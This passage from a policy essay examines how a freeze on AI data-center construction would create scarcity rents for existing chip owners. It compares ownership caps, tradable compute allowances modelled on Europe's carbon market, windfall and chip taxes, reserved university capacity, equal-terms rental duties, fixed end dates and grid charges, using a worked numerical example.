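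Rules that favor small companies also give large companies a reason to use small ones as fronts. In a US auction, two small companies linked to the television company Dish Network won $13.3 billion of the $45 billion in licenses sold (Fortune's *FCC moves to stop giant companies claiming small business credits in auctions* (2015)). They claimed more than $3 billion in small-business discounts. Regulators refused the discounts because Dish had supplied most of the capital and had contracted to build and run the companies' network (Next TV's *FCC Releases Text of Dish DE Decision*). A hyperscaler could similarly finance a startup, have it buy reserved permits, and rent all of the startup's chips. To catch this, a regulator would have to read loan agreements and service contracts as well as ownership records.

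A limit could also apply to existing chips. If no company could own more than 60 percent of them, the owner would have to sell 40,000. Buyers who expected three more years of shortage would pay up to $1.7 billion for the right to collect the rent, so the owner might lose very little. The price would stay at $4, though the entrant would have a second supplier. The owner could avoid the limit by selling its sites and leasing them back for ten years, unless the law also counted leased chips.

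### Tradable allowances

A compute version of Europe's carbon market would require a tradable allowance for each of the 100,000 chips, old and new. If the government gave all the allowances to the owner, the result would be the same as under the plain freeze. If it sold them all, it would collect the whole $1.4 billion.

Compute costs $4 whether companies pay for their allowances or get them free, because a company that uses a free allowance gives up the chance to sell it and so charges customers as if it had paid for it. *CO2 Cost Pass Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) found this effect in Europe's carbon market. Power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed 60 to 100 percent of the cost of allowances into electricity prices, though they had received most of them free. In a model of four countries with allowances at €20 a tonne, the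 free allowances were worth €5.3 billion to €7.7 billion a year to the companies.

The European Union responded by making most power companies buy their allowances from 2013. Governments collected €42 billion from auctions between 2012 and June 2019, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020). Most industrial companies still got free allowances. Carbon Market Watch, which campaigns against free allowances, published *Europe's industry polluters make €50 billion in carbon market windfall profits* (2021). Its total comes from a study by the consultancy CE Delft, *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS* (2021). The study also counts profits from surplus allowances and cheap foreign credits, so higher product prices explain only part of the €50 billion.

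A government that sells every allowance might still not capture all the rent. In Sijm and colleagues' model, with perfect competition and fixed demand, power companies' profits rose by about €6 billion even if they bought all their allowances. Nuclear plants needed no allowances but still received the higher electricity price. If a compute law required allowances for electricity instead of chips, owners of the most efficient chips would gain in the same way.

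The European Court of Auditors found that basing free emissions allowances on past emissions gave many companies too many allowances, especially after the 2008 recession cut production. A data center owner that expected a law granting free allowances based on past use could run idle chips to raise its baseline.

In theory, the initial allocation of allowances wouldn't affect how compute is eventually used, because companies could trade them. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that this fails for AI because trading costs are substantial. In the example, an owner that holds every allowance can also refuse to sell to the entrant.

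Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose allowances for running AI models. They exclude training, for fear of harming research, and cover only companies above a set amount of computing. Each company i would receive

A_i = O_i × B × C_i

where O_i is the number of operations it performs, B is a benchmark for power per operation, and C_i is a factor the regulator can adjust, for example to penalize monopolistic conduct. A company whose chips use E_i of power per operation can then perform A_i / E_i operations. If the large owner's new chips use 20 percent less power than the benchmark, its allowances cover 125 percent of its computing, and it can sell the surplus. If the entrant rents old chips that use 30 percent more, its allowances cover only 77 percent.

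To predict the effect, Bornstein and Bedi assume that a company weighs the benefit of more computing, x, against a cost of a per operation. Their measure of performance improves as x^(−k) shrinks. The company's best choice is

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1)) without allowances, and x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)) with them

where b is the price of an allowance for one operation. Since b is positive, the company computes less. If k is 1 and b equals a, the cut is 29 percent. The company's free allowances don't appear in the formula, so they affect its profit but not its computing. With these numbers, a company comes out ahead if its free allowances cover more than 83 percent of the computing it used to do. Simulations in the paper similarly show less computing in every case and higher utility for companies with enough free allowances.

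But the proof takes the price b as given, and the allocation rule doesn't fix total compute. A company that performs more operations has a larger O_i and gets more allowances, an effect missing from the model. The rule also rewards efficient chips more than efficient software. If a startup learns to serve its customers with half the operations, its later allocation falls by half.

Bornstein and Bedi expect academics and small companies to earn money by selling spare allowances, but a university below the computing threshold would receive no allowances to sell.

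They favor free allowances because companies might otherwise move abroad, which they call "AI leakage". European companies made the same argument about carbon. *Free allowance allocation in the EU ETS* found no strong evidence that the carbon market had hurt the competitiveness of regulated industries, and concluded that many free allowances went to plants that were probably not at risk. AI companies can move computing abroad more easily than a steelmaker can move a mill, if foreign data centers have room. But they can't move an existing powered building, so giving its owner free allowances would do little to keep it in the country.

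### Taxes on windfalls and compute

In the example, a tax of $1 per chip-hour halves the owner's rent and leaves the price at $4. The owner can't pass the tax on, because $4 is already the most customers will pay if they are to buy time on all 100,000 chips. The price stays at $4 for any tax up to $2. Above $2, the owner no longer covers its full costs and has no reason to replace chips as they fail.

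A windfall tax applies only to the extra profit from the freeze, so the government has to estimate what compute would have cost without it. If the market price is $4 and officials estimate $3 when the true figure is $2, a 50 percent tax collects half as much as it should. Forward prices would be a poor guide because they were far from actual B200 rents in 2026.

A tax on rental income alone could make access to chips worse. The owner uses 60,000 of its 100,000 chips itself and receives no rent for them. With a 50 percent windfall tax on rentals, it keeps $3 an hour from a chip it rents out, but the same chip may be worth $4 an hour to its own AI division. The owner therefore has a reason to take chips back from the entrant. Taxing every chip, whoever uses it, avoids this problem.

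In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey taxes and permits for an economy in which AI can do all essential work. They expect a tax on tokens to reduce inequality at first, but to matter less as income shifts from AI software to scarce hardware such as chips and robots. Companies could also avoid a token tax by manipulating the price they report for AI services, which is probably easier than disguising the rent on a chip. Taxing hardware would not change who owns it, so Growiec and colleagues favor universal basic capital, under which everyone would hold a share of the assets but could not sell that share.

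Existing proposals for small levies would capture little of a scarcity rent. Valenti's *The Intelligence Dividend* suggests a fee of about half a cent per GPU-hour at large AI sites. In the example, this fee would raise $3.5 million a year, or 0.25 percent of the owner's rent. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal to curb emissions with a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. That tax would take less than 5 percent of the rent if each chip used as much power as an H100.

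The government could spend tax revenue on access, but this wouldn't increase the supply of chips. Giving the university enough money for 10,000 chips would cost $156 million a year. The university's extra spending would raise the price to $4.22, and the entrant would lose about 1,800 chips.

### Reserved chips and exempt clusters

Reserving 10,000 chips for the university has the same effect on the entrant. Total rent doesn't fall in this example, because the higher price on the remaining 90,000 chips makes up for the discount. If buyers were more sensitive to price, the owner would lose some of the rent. If several small users qualified for the reserved chips, officials would have to choose among them, much as Singapore chose among applicants for new capacity.

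Anyone who gets a chip for $2 an hour when the market price is $4 can profit by reselling access to it. On 10,000 chips, the profit would be $140 million a year. A regulator could ban resale and check who was running jobs on the reserved chips, but a company might still gain access by sponsoring a professor's project.

Exempting a university cluster from the freeze helps the entrant. If the university builds its own 10,000-chip cluster, it no longer needs to rent, so the market price falls to $3.80. The country then has 110,000 chips, 10 percent more than the cap allows. Anyone who wants a freeze to limit compute has to decide whether public research justifies that growth. New York's moratorium allows such growth by exempting universities and Empire AI.

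If a freeze exempted university data centers, companies would have a strong reason to exploit the exemption. A developer could pay for a university's data center in return for most of the computing time. The law could limit commercial use to, say, 10 percent, but inspectors would have to distinguish academic research from a sponsor's product development.

### Renting on equal terms

A duty to rent on equal terms addresses an owner's refusal to rent chips to a competitor, which the example has not included so far. Suppose the owner takes back 15,000 of the entrant's 35,000 chips to protect its own AI products. A regulator could order it to rent to the entrant at the price its own division pays. The market price would stay at $4, and the owner would lose only the gain from weakening a competitor.

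Price is an unreliable test of whether an owner treats its own division and outside customers equally. The owner could charge everyone $6, because its own division's payments stay within the company. It could also demand three-year contracts and large prepayments from all customers, knowing that the entrant couldn't meet those terms. To detect favoritism, the regulator would need to see the waiting list, the type of chip each customer received, how often machines failed, and how the owner assigned chips to its own teams.

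The regulator might set a maximum price instead. At $2.50, the three users would want 160,000 chips, so someone would still have to decide who went without. If the owner made that decision, the lower price could increase its power over customers.

Established companies often argue that requiring them to give competitors access to their infrastructure discourages newcomers from building their own. TELUS, a large Canadian phone company, complained that regional competitors "exploit lax deployment requirements and mandated roaming". Mandated roaming requires TELUS to let those competitors' customers use its network. The objection is weak under a construction freeze, because newcomers aren't allowed to build anyway.

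### A fixed end date

An end date doesn't change the $4 price during the freeze, but it reduces the owner's total gain. Two years of rent come to $2.8 billion, whereas the same rent would be worth $14 billion at a 10 percent discount rate if investors expected it to last forever. An end date also requires less information from a regulator than any of the other designs.

The shortage would outlast the freeze, however, because new data centers take time to build. If construction took 18 months, a two-year freeze would produce three and a half years of rent, or $4.9 billion. Allowing companies to obtain permits, order equipment and arrange grid connections during the freeze would shorten the wait, but large companies could better afford to prepare sites they weren't yet allowed to build on.

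An owner could prolong its gain by requiring customers to sign three-year contracts just before the freeze ends. A rule letting customers cancel when new capacity opened would prevent this, though lenders might then charge the owner more. Owners might also persuade Congress to extend the freeze, and after one extension, investors would have little reason to believe the next deadline.

Another approach is to raise the cap on a published schedule. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China slow AI development together. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a limit that would let production of robots and compute quadruple each year. Compute has recently grown more slowly than that, so the limit would create scarcity only if demand surged, as it does in the scenario. The reviewer expects countries to fight over how to allocate robot permits. A limit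 per person would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to one based on how many robots each country already had.

### Charging data centers for the grid

Critics of moratoriums usually prefer to make data centers pay for the power lines and power plants they require. Depp recommends minimum bills, collateral, and fees for companies that abandon a project. Depp's essay cites a count of 38 special electricity rates that utilities had set up for very large customers since 2018, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026. The AI Now Institute, which supports a moratorium, also wants data centers to pay the full cost of serving them.

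These charges raise the cost of compute much less than a freeze might. The AI Now Institute reports that large industrial users in Oregon used to pay about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while households paid 20. Charging a data center the household rate would add about 21 cents an hour to the cost of running an H100 and its share of the cooling. In the example, compute at that rate and without a freeze would cost $2.21 an hour, so the entrant could rent about 63,000 chips and the university about 9,000.

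Grid charges can still favor large companies. If only new data centers paid them, existing owners would receive the higher price for compute without paying the charges. The owner of 80,000 existing chips would earn an extra $118 million a year, less than a tenth of its rent under the freeze. Charging old and new data centers the same rates would remove that gain.

Collateral, like prepayment, is harder on companies with expensive capital. Suppose a utility asks for $1 million per megawatt on a 50-megawatt site. Using the capital costs from the earlier prepayment example, setting aside $50 million costs a large company $2.5 million a year (at 5 percent) and a startup $12.5 million (at 25 percent). If the site holds 14,300 Rubin chips, the difference is about 10 cents per chip-hour. The startup might also have trouble raising the $50 million. Exempting small sites would help, and a Texas law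 does so by limiting its charges to customers of 75 megawatts or more.

Some grid rules would recreate a freeze. The AI Now Institute lists a Maine limit of 25 percent on data centers' share of a power provider's in-state electricity sales. Once existing data centers reached that limit, a newcomer could get power from that provider only if one of them used less. Another proposal would let the grid operator cut off data centers when power is short. A company with sites in several regions could move its work elsewhere, while an entrant with one data center would have to stop.

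Depp also warns that established companies can usually handle complicated requirements on energy sources and labor more easily than newcomers. This warning also applies to the conditions S. 4214 sets for future data centers. A simple charge per megawatt would avoid much of this burden, but it would not cap compute or stop the largest companies from building faster than everyone else.
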